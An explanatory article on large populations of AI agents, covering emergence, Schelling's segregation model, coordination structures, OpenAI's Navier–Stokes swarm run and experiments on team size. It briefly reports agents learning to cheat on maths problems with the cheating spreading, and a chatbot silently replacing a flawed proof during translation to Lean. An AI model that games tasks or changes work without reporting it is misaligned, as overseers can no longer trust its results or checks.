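# Large populations of AI agents in cities and finance: coordination, emergent behaviour, prediction and control

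## What are large populations of AI agents, and what counts as emergent behaviour?

A large population of AI agents consists of hundreds or thousands of programs that act in a shared setting and respond to one another, each running on a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots). Researchers use these populations to simulate the residents of a city or the traders in a market. Companies use them to divide up large tasks, and agents with different owners can also interact in real markets and networks. These populations sometimes produce patterns that nobody programmed into the individual agents. Evidence for those patterns comes from simulations of people, laboratory experiments on the agents themselves, and records of agents acting in the world. A finding from one of these sources can't be applied to another without further argument.

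### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing between calls. An LLM agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message, in pursuit of a goal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that puts the goal, recent events and incoming messages into a prompt and reads the model's reply as an action. It then carries out the action, records what happened and starts again, with no person guiding each step.

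The harness also stores each agent's memory. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a "memory stream", a running list of its experiences in plain sentences. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program picks entries by how relevant, recent and important they are. From time to time, the model also draws broader conclusions from the entries ("reflection") and writes plans for the day, and the program adds these conclusions and plans to the stream.

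This design lets mistakes accumulate. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, describes an agent that has no food but answers "a bagel" when asked what it is eating. That answer enters later prompts, and the agent stops looking for a meal. In another example, an agent replies "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe while a separate call to the model sends it exploring. The agent that asked may then try to mine with a pickaxe it never received.

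That second error has crossed from one agent to another, which cannot happen when a researcher simply runs one model many times. Ten thousand separate calls, each with a different invented persona, amount to a survey of the model. In a population, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, write this as

x(t + 1) = f(x(t)),

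where x(t) lists the states of all N agents at time t and f takes the whole list. Without interaction the equation breaks up into N separate ones, each with a single agent's state in it.

A small example is the DeGroot model, in which each agent holds an opinion, represented by a number, and repeatedly replaces it with the average of its neighbours' opinions. Under a wide range of starting conditions, all agents end up with the same opinion, although agreement is not part of the rule. Hegselmann and Krause added a rule that agents ignore opinions too far from their own, which can instead split the population into lasting groups with different opinions.

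Agents can act alike without coordinating. If a thousand of them share a model, they may all sell the same stock on the same news without communicating. This is correlated behaviour, meaning similar choices that come from a common model, training or data. To an outside observer, it can look just like coordination.

### Three uses of the word "agents"

Some agents are simulated people. They extend an older method, the agent-based model, which derives large-scale patterns from many individual decision makers following set rules. Results from simulated people apply to real people only to the extent that someone has checked them against real people. Believability ratings don't measure how closely agents match human behaviour, since agents can be rated more believable than humans. Park and colleagues asked 100 evaluators to rank interview answers by believability, and their full agent design earned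 a rating of 29.89, against 22.95 for human crowdworkers who had studied the same characters and written answers in their voices.

A more serious difficulty is that trivial edits can change a simulation's results. Ju and colleagues compared simulated opinion dynamics with established mathematical models and found that the quality of the simulation changed with minor rewording, and even with added whitespace. They used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes. But however small the error, a researcher without a reference to compare against cannot know beforehand which edits will change the result.

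Other agents work together on a shared task. They form a swarm when they share a goal, exchange messages and divide the work. The survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites the software systems ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose designers used prompts to assign roles such as product manager and programmer. The evidence here is more direct because people can test whether the code runs. It shows what such systems can do, but it is weak evidence about human teams, even when the agents have human job titles.

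Finally, agents can represent different owners, as when two competing shops each let an agent set their prices. Wang and colleagues cover competition, but their leading example is a debate in which a judge agent picks the winner, and one designer created both debaters and the judge. Agents that represent different owners in practice have no common designer, and perhaps nobody can read all their instructions. Researchers can use a laboratory version to test how particular models behave under particular payoffs. Records from a real market show what happened there, but there is usually no second run under different conditions to compare them with.

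### Schelling's row

The standard illustration of a group pattern that no member sought is older than language models. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 70 people of two kinds in a row, using random digits to decide the order. With o for one kind and x for the other, the row starts like this:

```
oxoooxxoxooxxooxxxoxxoxxooxxooxxooxxoxoxooxxxoxxoooooxxxoooxooxxoxoxxo
```

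Each person wants at least half of the eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of the same kind. (Near the ends there are fewer neighbours to count.) At the start 26 people are discontented. They take turns from left to right, and each moves to the nearest spot that meets the demand. The first to go is the x in second place, with only one other x among its five neighbours. It passes six people and settles between the eighth and the ninth, where four of its eight neighbours are of its own kind. After everyone discontented has had a turn, the row looks like this:

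```
ooooooooxxxxoxxxxxxxxxooooxxoooxoxoxxxoxxxxxxxxxooooooooooooooooxxxxxx
```

The moves leave eight people newly discontented. A second round satisfies them, and the row settles into six blocks of one kind, averaging about twelve people each. By Schelling's count, 81.5% of neighbours are now alike, though nobody asked for more than half, and 30 of the 70 people have no neighbour of the other kind. Alternating the two kinds would also have satisfied everyone. Schelling got a similar result on a 13-by-16 board with some empty squares, where the share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths.

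Anyone who moves changes two neighbourhoods, the old one and the new one, and either change can make someone else want to move. Schelling compared the outcome to depressions and inflation, "aggregate results that the individual neither intends nor needs to be aware of". He also warned that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they produce.

Later work supports the warning. In *The Math of Segregation* (American Scientist, 2013), Brian Hayes ran a version of the model on a grid in which discontented agents jump to random vacant squares. When agents demanded that well over three-quarters of their neighbours be like them, they kept moving and never separated by colour. But in a one-dimensional version with different rules for moving, mathematicians have shown that any demand above one half ends in complete separation.

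Adding people to a population can create more blocks of like people without making the blocks bigger. Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg studied a ring in which everyone looks w places to each side and wants at least half the people in that stretch to match. They proved that the blocks grow no faster than w², however many people the ring holds. A run of w + 1 like people gives each member a permanent local majority, so none of them ever moves, and these fixed runs limit how far neighbouring blocks can spread.

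Schelling's model shows that a mild preference is enough to produce strong separation. It doesn't establish why real cities are segregated, because it leaves out law, money and organised exclusion. Schelling himself conceded that individual choice might rank only third among the causes.

### A test for emergence

Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that comes from interaction between agents and is not written into any single agent's instructions. Unintended behaviour is behaviour the developers neither asked for nor wanted. Behaviour can be both, or one without the other. In the small town that Park and colleagues built, some agents walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because the words "dorm bathroom" suggested a room for several people. This was unintended, but it did not come from interaction. Some agents also began having lunch at the bar. Park and colleagues explain that the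 agents had learned of more places and chose among them less typically. A habit shared by many agents can therefore come from how each one makes choices, rather than from their interaction.

Three questions help sort such cases. Did anyone tell the agents to produce the pattern? Did training produce it, so that a single agent would show it alone? Does it disappear when the same agents run with the same prompts but without contact? In Schelling's row, the rule doesn't mention blocks, the people have no training, and nobody moves if they stop caring who lives next door.

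With language models, the second question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can read what a model has absorbed from its training text the way they can read Schelling's rule. Researchers can instead present the same situation to one agent in isolation, or swap in a different model and see whether the pattern persists. The third question can mislead on its own, because an instruction relayed from agent to agent also stops spreading when the messages stop, so a pattern has to pass all three tests to count as emergent.

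*Generative Agents* simulated a town of 25 agents, running on ChatGPT, for two days of game time. At the start, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, a memory of wanting to throw a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents knew about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had learned of it. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go.

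The party itself was an instruction, but news of it spread through the agents' conversations, without which only one agent would have known. This spread is a modest kind of emergence. Training may have contributed to it. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, had made the agents too cooperative, so they may pass on an invitation more readily than people would.

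*Project Sid* makes bigger claims, based on agents in the block-building game Minecraft. In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities lived in one village and shared the goal of surviving and building an efficient village. Within 20 minutes they had taken on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer, which mostly lasted. When the team removed the module that let each agent infer the others' aims, the roles did not last and the agents resembled one another. This comes close to answering the third question, but falls short because the agents still lived side by side.

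The result looks somewhat weaker on the other two questions. Nobody assigned the roles, but the village's goal shaped them. A village told to be martial produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic one produced curators and collectors. The idea that a village has farmers and guards is also common in the text that language models learn from. *Project Sid* itself concedes that models trained on existing human knowledge cannot show democracy or money arising for the first time. Only the allocation of roles emerged, such as which agent became the farmer.

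Other results in the report are weaker candidates for emergence. Agents paid about 20% of their goods in tax because the law they had been given set that rate. A parody religion, Pastafarianism, spread through a run of 500 agents, but the designers had created 20 priests with a strong drive to convert others. The measure was also generous, since any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Converts could move up the scale but not down, so the measured spread could never fall. The best candidate for emergence in that run is that towns developed different fashions in conversation, with environmental themes in one and pranks in another, even though all the agents except the priests had randomly generated personalities. But this was a single run, with no comparison run in which the agents could not talk.

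### From 25 agents to 10,000

Populations have grown quickly since the 25 agents of 2023. *Project Sid* reached more than 1,000 a year later. At that size the game server could not keep up and agents intermittently stopped responding, so the paper's findings on culture come from the run of 500. The simulator AgentSociety passed 10,000 simulated residents in 2025, and OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on shared work in September 2026.

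These numbers are hard to compare because the agents operate in different settings. Before *Project Sid*, researchers had already filled simulated social networks with up to 18,000 personas, but those settings were much more restricted than an open game world. How much a population can do together depends at least as much on what each agent can perceive and change, and on who can message whom, as on its size.

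## How are thousands of agents coordinated?

Anyone who puts thousands of agents on one task must decide who controls what each agent does and who can message whom. The pattern of possible messages is the population's topology. Wang and colleagues write it as a graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of links between them. Some topologies that suit ten agents become unusable with ten thousand, mostly because there are too many messages to handle.

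### Fifty million pairs

If n agents can all talk to each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, one for each pair. The 25 agents in Park and colleagues' town had 300 possible links, while 10,000 agents would have 49,995,000. If those 10,000 agents form a tree, in which every agent except the one at the top has exactly one manager, they need only 9,999 links.

Every message an agent reads takes up prompt space and computing time, while an unused link takes up neither. If each of 10,000 agents sent every other agent one 100-token message an hour (a token is a word or part of a word), each agent would have to read about a million tokens an hour before doing any work of its own. Large populations therefore need a way to keep most messages from reaching most agents.

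### One orchestrator and its workers

The simplest way to coordinate agents is to have one agent, the orchestrator, do all the delegating. It splits the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results, and the workers never talk to each other. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a working example, the Research feature of the chatbot Claude.

When a user asks a question, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside the prompt, because the plan could be lost when the program cuts the prompt off at 200,000 tokens. It then writes assignments for several subagents, typically three to five. Each assignment contains an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own prompt, and return condensed findings. The lead agent reads these and either orders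 more research or stops. Finally, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

Early versions failed mostly because the lead agent delegated badly. It sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave a short instruction like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers added rules to the prompt that called for one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They still found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

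Another weakness is that the lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. While it waits, it can't redirect the subagents, and a subagent that finds nothing useful can't warn the others.

In Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing up the work, since a single agent given as many tokens as the team might have closed part of the gap. Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to the extra tokens.

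This arrangement would fail long before it reached 10,000 workers. If each worker sent back a 1,000-token report, the reports would total ten million tokens, but a 200,000-token prompt can hold only 200 of them.

### Trees of managers

The obvious remedy is to put managers between the top and the bottom. With ten subordinates per manager, 10,000 agents fit into five levels, and no agent reads more than ten reports. Each manager splits its assignment into narrower ones for its subordinates, then summarizes their results for the level above.

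Detail is lost as reports move up the hierarchy. In this example, nearly 9,000 agents at the bottom level write about nine million tokens of reports, while the agent at the top reads 10,000 tokens. Three layers of managers condense each finding on the way up. If each layer keeps a given detail nine times out of ten, the detail reaches the top 73% of the time. A strange result that looks like a mistake may well be among the first details dropped, even though it could be a discovery.

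A manager that misreads its assignment also misdirects every agent below it. Two agents at the bottom of different branches can be eight links apart, so one may spend hours on a problem the other has already solved.

### Fixed graphs

A developer can also do without managers and give each agent a fixed list of contacts. Each agent then makes decisions using its own work and whatever its contacts send, such as a partial result or a vote. The pattern of links between agents determines how fast information spreads. A ring of 10,000 agents, each linked to its two neighbours, needs only 10,000 links, but a message takes 5,000 steps to reach the far side. If each agent instead has 20 randomly chosen contacts, there are about 100,000 links and a message reaches nearly everyone in four steps.

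Multi-agent methods that predate language models offer further ways to reduce communication. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which an agent transmits only when something has changed, and others that learn which links to use as the task develops. These systems usually pass numbers between agents, but when agents use language, every recipient also has to interpret the message.

When coordination fails, it is typically because agents agree too early or only with their neighbours. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard studied this with a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to work out the country. According to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, agents could pass their guesses to one listener, broadcast them to others, or send them to a manager that returned an opinion. A round ended when at least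 85% of the agents agreed three times in a row, or when the steps ran out. In large populations, the agents split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming one another's answer. This is a laboratory result on a guessing game, and agents might have more reason to change their answers in a task with intermediate steps they could check.

### Shared boards

Agents can coordinate by leaving notes on a shared board for others to read. The idea goes back to the "blackboard systems" of the 1970s, such as the speech-recognition program Hearsay-II, whose modules posted and revised guesses in a common workspace. A sender doesn't need to know who will find a note useful, and an agent that joins late can catch up by reading the board. Agents can also choose their own tasks from the board, so nobody has to assign them.

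Agents can gain influence on a message board by posting the most useful information. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that when OpenAI agents coordinated an attack through a message board in July 2026, the leaders were largely the agents that had come across important information and shared it.

Shared files can also serve as a board. Programming agents that edit the same files communicate through the changes they make, which Wang and colleagues classify as implicit communication. These agents can easily undo one another's work. Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose agents can make conflicting changes to one project. Programmers prevent accidental overwriting by giving each agent a separate working copy or separate files, but somebody still has to merge the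 copies.

On a board, two agents can also start the same job before either has posted a claim to it, and a busy board soon contains more than any agent can read. Open communication spreads bad methods as well as good ones. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that when Google DeepMind put 100 agents on maths problems, some learned to cheat and the cheating spread to others.

### Bidding for tasks

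Tasks can also be assigned through a small market in which agents bid for them. In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent with a task to assign announces it, along with any requirements. Other agents reply with bids that describe how well suited they are to do it. The announcer picks a winner, which reports back when it has finished. Any agent can announce one task and bid for another, so the population needs no permanent managers.

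Bidding works best when agents differ in ways they can state truthfully, such as which tools they have or how busy they are. Identical copies are likely to give similar estimates of their own ability, so their bids do little to show which copy should get the task. The estimates may also be wrong. Bidding is also inefficient in large populations, because an agent that announces a task to everyone else in a population of 10,000 can receive 9,999 bids, all but one of them useless.

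With or without bidding, agents can take longer to decide who should do a small job than to do it. In an informal test by the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, 50 agents in Minecraft had three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

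Developers can combine these arrangements. For example, a tree can have a board at each level, and an orchestrator can put its subtasks out to bid. In September 2026, OpenAI combined free communication within groups of agents with human direction from above.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had proved that such a flow can break down.

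The effort had begun a week earlier, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They put groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model, on every open prize problem and on several easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions. Proving version A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. The researchers gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents worked on both possible answers.

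Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and unexpectedly found a breakdown in them. In response, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result in their prompts. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

The groups tried different approaches. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the groups. One group given these prompts reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

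TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives 10,000 agents as the maximum for the whole effort, but OpenAI reports that about 10,000 ran at once in the successful group alone.

On this problem, the 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. Each agent averaged 270 messages, or about three an hour, and 13 million tokens. The agents produced roughly 48,000 tokens, or about a hundred pages of text, for every message sent.

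These averages are rough. The totals may include messages from other groups that worked on the problem, in which case agents in the successful group sent fewer on average. But the pace probably rose towards the end. The Euler work took 50 of the 88 hours, so agents that joined afterwards had at most 38 hours. If they sent most of the messages, they each sent about seven an hour.

Even at seven messages an hour, an agent produced at least about 20,000 tokens between messages, so the agents worked mostly alone. OpenAI hasn't said whether each message went to one agent or to many. If each went to only one, at most 5.4% of the 50 million possible pairs of agents ever exchanged a message.

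The researchers did much of the coordinating between groups. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved agents to the most promising question and decided when groups should learn from each other. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). In effect, the researchers acted as the orchestrator with the help of a summarising program, and each group under them was a swarm. OpenAI hasn't described how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work among themselves, which would be the most useful detail for anyone building a similar system.

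NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes part of the run cost $6–10 million, based on the public price of OpenAI's most advanced released model. The run shows that a swarm of this size can produce a major result when people steer it, but OpenAI ran it only once, without a smaller group for comparison, so the run doesn't show how much the swarm contributed. Noam Brown, who leads public discussion of OpenAI's multi-agent work, gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model.

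The source of the ideas is also disputed. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot, on related problems. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped train its models. If the agents got a hint, less of the result is due to their own search.

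### What became of the proof

The Lean code compiled without errors, and by late September mathematicians largely accepted the result as correct. They found the 166-page paper nearly unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the code also give different bounds on pressure and prove them differently.

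Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct form is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. The successful check of the code therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original argument. The same problem can occur in any chain of agents, because an agent may repair or replace the work it receives without reporting the change, and a check at the end won't reveal it.

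Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is right. By early November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution, and OpenAI thought its models might have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem looks secure, but people still need to check the written argument. As of September, the Clay Institute hadn't accepted the result, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* predicted that a full review would take at least two years. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

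On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force on the fluid. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, whose proof applies a smooth outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported later that month that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result, and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

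### From written roles to joint training

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers wrote the division of labour into prompts by hand and noted that language models were not yet good at delegating to other agents in real time. Epoch AI, a research institute, predicted that August that training would make such prompts unnecessary, as it had done for "let's think step by step", a phrase people used to add to questions. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every task, and the agents doing a task often have more information about how to split it than the person who wrote the prompt.

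Wang and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to automate part of team design. In ADAS, one agent designs, programs and tests new roles for others, while Virtual Lab recruits a team to suit the problem. But both systems still build teams from models that had learned to work alone.

Brown regards that solitary training as the main obstacle. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises several interviews in which he said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and attributed the success mainly to more general and powerful models. OpenAI hasn't published the method.

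In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. This is harder with groups, partly because when a hundred agents succeed together, the reward doesn't show whose message helped, or whether a message that interrupted nine agents to help a tenth was worth sending.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, simplified the problem when it trained the agent swarm of Kimi K2.5. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, so a change in the results reflects a change in how the orchestrator delegates.

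The orchestrator still tended to do everything itself, one step after another, so the researchers added a reward for starting subagents in parallel and phased it out during training. That reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to start subagents with nothing useful to do, so they added another for finished subtasks. They also measured time by the slowest subagent in each batch plus the orchestrator's own steps, so that splitting a task would only help if it shortened the longest piece.

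Kimi's method teaches one agent to manage subagents, but the subagents don't learn to talk to each other as equals. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes training models to converse through games between a speaker and a listener. The models learn to express as much confidence as their accuracy justifies, to accept good arguments while resisting bad ones, and to report their reasoning faithfully. The first two skills address problems that designers had to handle in older arrangements, such as unreliable bids and agents that agree with whoever spoke last. Stengel-Eskin often uses games between smaller models to train larger ones, so it is unclear how well the skills carry over to groups of thousands.

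Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, had expected people to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing), he concedes that he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". The Navier–Stokes run only partly supports this view, because people still decided what each group should try and when groups should share their findings.

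Joint training also makes coordination harder to inspect. When Anthropic's subagents duplicated a search, engineers could trace the mistake to a vague instruction and rewrite it. If a model learned how to delegate in training, developers have no instruction to rewrite, so they have to retrain the model or change which agents can communicate.

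## When does adding more agents help?

A larger swarm of agents can finish a task sooner, or it can produce a better result than a smaller group could reach with any amount of time. OpenAI promises both in its developer guide to GPT‑5.6, claiming that several agents bring "faster task completion as well as higher intelligence". Speed is easy to measure, but showing that the result is better takes a careful experiment. Almost all the evidence comes from laboratory tests on agents, not from simulations of people or from agents in real-world use.

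### Equal budgets

Suppose ten agents solve a problem in an hour, and a single agent fails to solve it in the same time. The ten agents used about ten times as much computation, so we can't tell from this comparison whether working together helped. A fair test should give the single agent ten hours. It should also include ten agents that work separately for an hour, with only their best answer counted, because ten attempts are more likely than one to produce a good answer.

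Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, turn this requirement into a number, the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the team's score, and Φ_S is the best score a single agent can get with the team's whole budget. Suppose a team scores 60, while a single agent scores 40 with a tenth of the budget and 55 with all of it. The team scores 50% higher than the agent with the smaller budget, but Γ is only 1.09 because most of that improvement came from the larger budget.

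Anthropic's recent work on finding software vulnerabilities shows why such a control matters. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coordinated agents found more vulnerabilities than independent ones, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

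### Stepping on toes

Economists use a parameter called λ, or "stepping on toes", to describe how well a job divides among workers. Together, n workers do only as much as n^λ workers would if they didn't get in each other's way. At λ = 1 the job divides perfectly, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied this to swarms. Understanding AI reports his estimate that swarms of GPT‑5.6 Sol have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, which he considers much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. If λ stays in that range whatever the size of the swarm, the effect of adding agents is as follows:

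| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Extra computation for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 16 to 100 times |

A job that takes one agent 1,000 hours would therefore take 1,000 agents between 8 and 32 hours. The agents would work 8,000 to 32,000 hours in total, compared with 1,000 for the single agent.

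The formula compares finishing times, so it doesn't apply to a job that a lone agent would never finish. It also can't describe a group that gets worse as it grows, because with any λ above zero, another agent always helps at least a little. Experiments have found both cases.

### Ten agents or a hundred?

In 2024, Qian and colleagues introduced MacNet, an early attempt to measure how the number of agents affects performance. It arranged agents in a fixed graph without loops and passed work only between neighbours, which kept prompts from becoming too long as the system grew to more than a thousand agents. As agents were added, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off.

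In more recent results, the biggest gain came between 1 and 10 agents, according to Understanding AI's report on the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. After two hours, the 100 agents had used ten times as many agent-hours as the group of 10, so their lead is what we would expect if extra agents added little besides speed.

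*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with lone agents in more detail. The researchers set 12 tasks, including speeding up graphics-chip code and writing formal proofs, and let each agent work for 12 hours. The agents ran on Qwen3.8‑27B, a fairly small model. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. With 100 agents, the researchers could run each one alone, form ten teams of ten, or form one team of 100. Teams had no manager, only a forum where members posted what they had tried.

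Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The researchers also ran one big team on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The big team's score fell on all four tasks when it grew from 64 agents to 100, and on two of them it then scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

The explanation is statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

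μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100, and is zero for one. On a task called Graph Node Classification, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives about 82 points for the best of 100 loners and 92 for the best of ten teams. The loners have more chances to be lucky, but the teams start so much higher that they win anyway. One team of 100 has a single chance, so it has to win on its average alone.

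On this task, the formula predicted a 13% advantage for the small teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. It correctly predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It predicts poorly when many attempts fail outright or many scores are close to the maximum.

The evidence that small teams do better than agents working alone is fairly strong, but the evidence that they do better than one big team is weaker. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran each team size above ten only one to five times. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so part of the decline may come from the forum's design. Ten also isn't always the best size. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 did best, and both reached the maximum score. The method also needs a reliable scorer, because otherwise somebody has to work out which of the ten teams is right.

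### Problems that lone agents didn't solve

Park, Kontonis and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, looked for results that a lone agent couldn't reach at all. They used teams of three to five identical agents with no manager. Each agent had to claim a numbered slot and declare an approach different from those already taken. The agents logged their results and failures in shared files. An agent could adopt a teammate's method only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one variation of its own.

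The first test used the 25 public games of ARC‑AGI‑3, which come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because stronger models already succeed on these games. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. It took the best of 33 independent agents to match a team of five, and the best of 13 to match a team of three.

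The whole gain from using teams came from four games, and most games remained unsolved with either teams or lone agents. Lone agents failed all 64 attempts at one game, LP85, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

In those comparisons, teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But the 33 independent agents that matched a team of five used 4.9 times as many tokens as that team, so the teams' extra tokens don't explain the result.

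The researchers also tested a single agent allowed as many moves as the whole team. On LP85, this agent never got beyond 10% on the later levels, while the team reached 65% for the full game. On a second game, SB26, the team solved the final level in 15% of trials, five independent agents in about 8%, and the single agent in none. This is the most direct evidence that a team can do more than save time. But it covers only two games, which the researchers picked because teams were already known to do well there. The limit also applied to moves in the game, not to the tokens used to think about them.

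A packing problem gave a similar result. Agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Sixty agents worked alone, and twenty teams had three agents each. Every agent had three hours, so both groups used the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best lone agent and 0.894 for the previous record.

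In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow to benefit from the idea. A second agent, working only from the first agent's message, wrote a version fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. Other teams considered the same search but never got it to run within the time limit.

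The last test was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, four communicating GPT‑5.6 Sol agents had written a 1,957-byte program. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution known to the researchers was 2,461 bytes.

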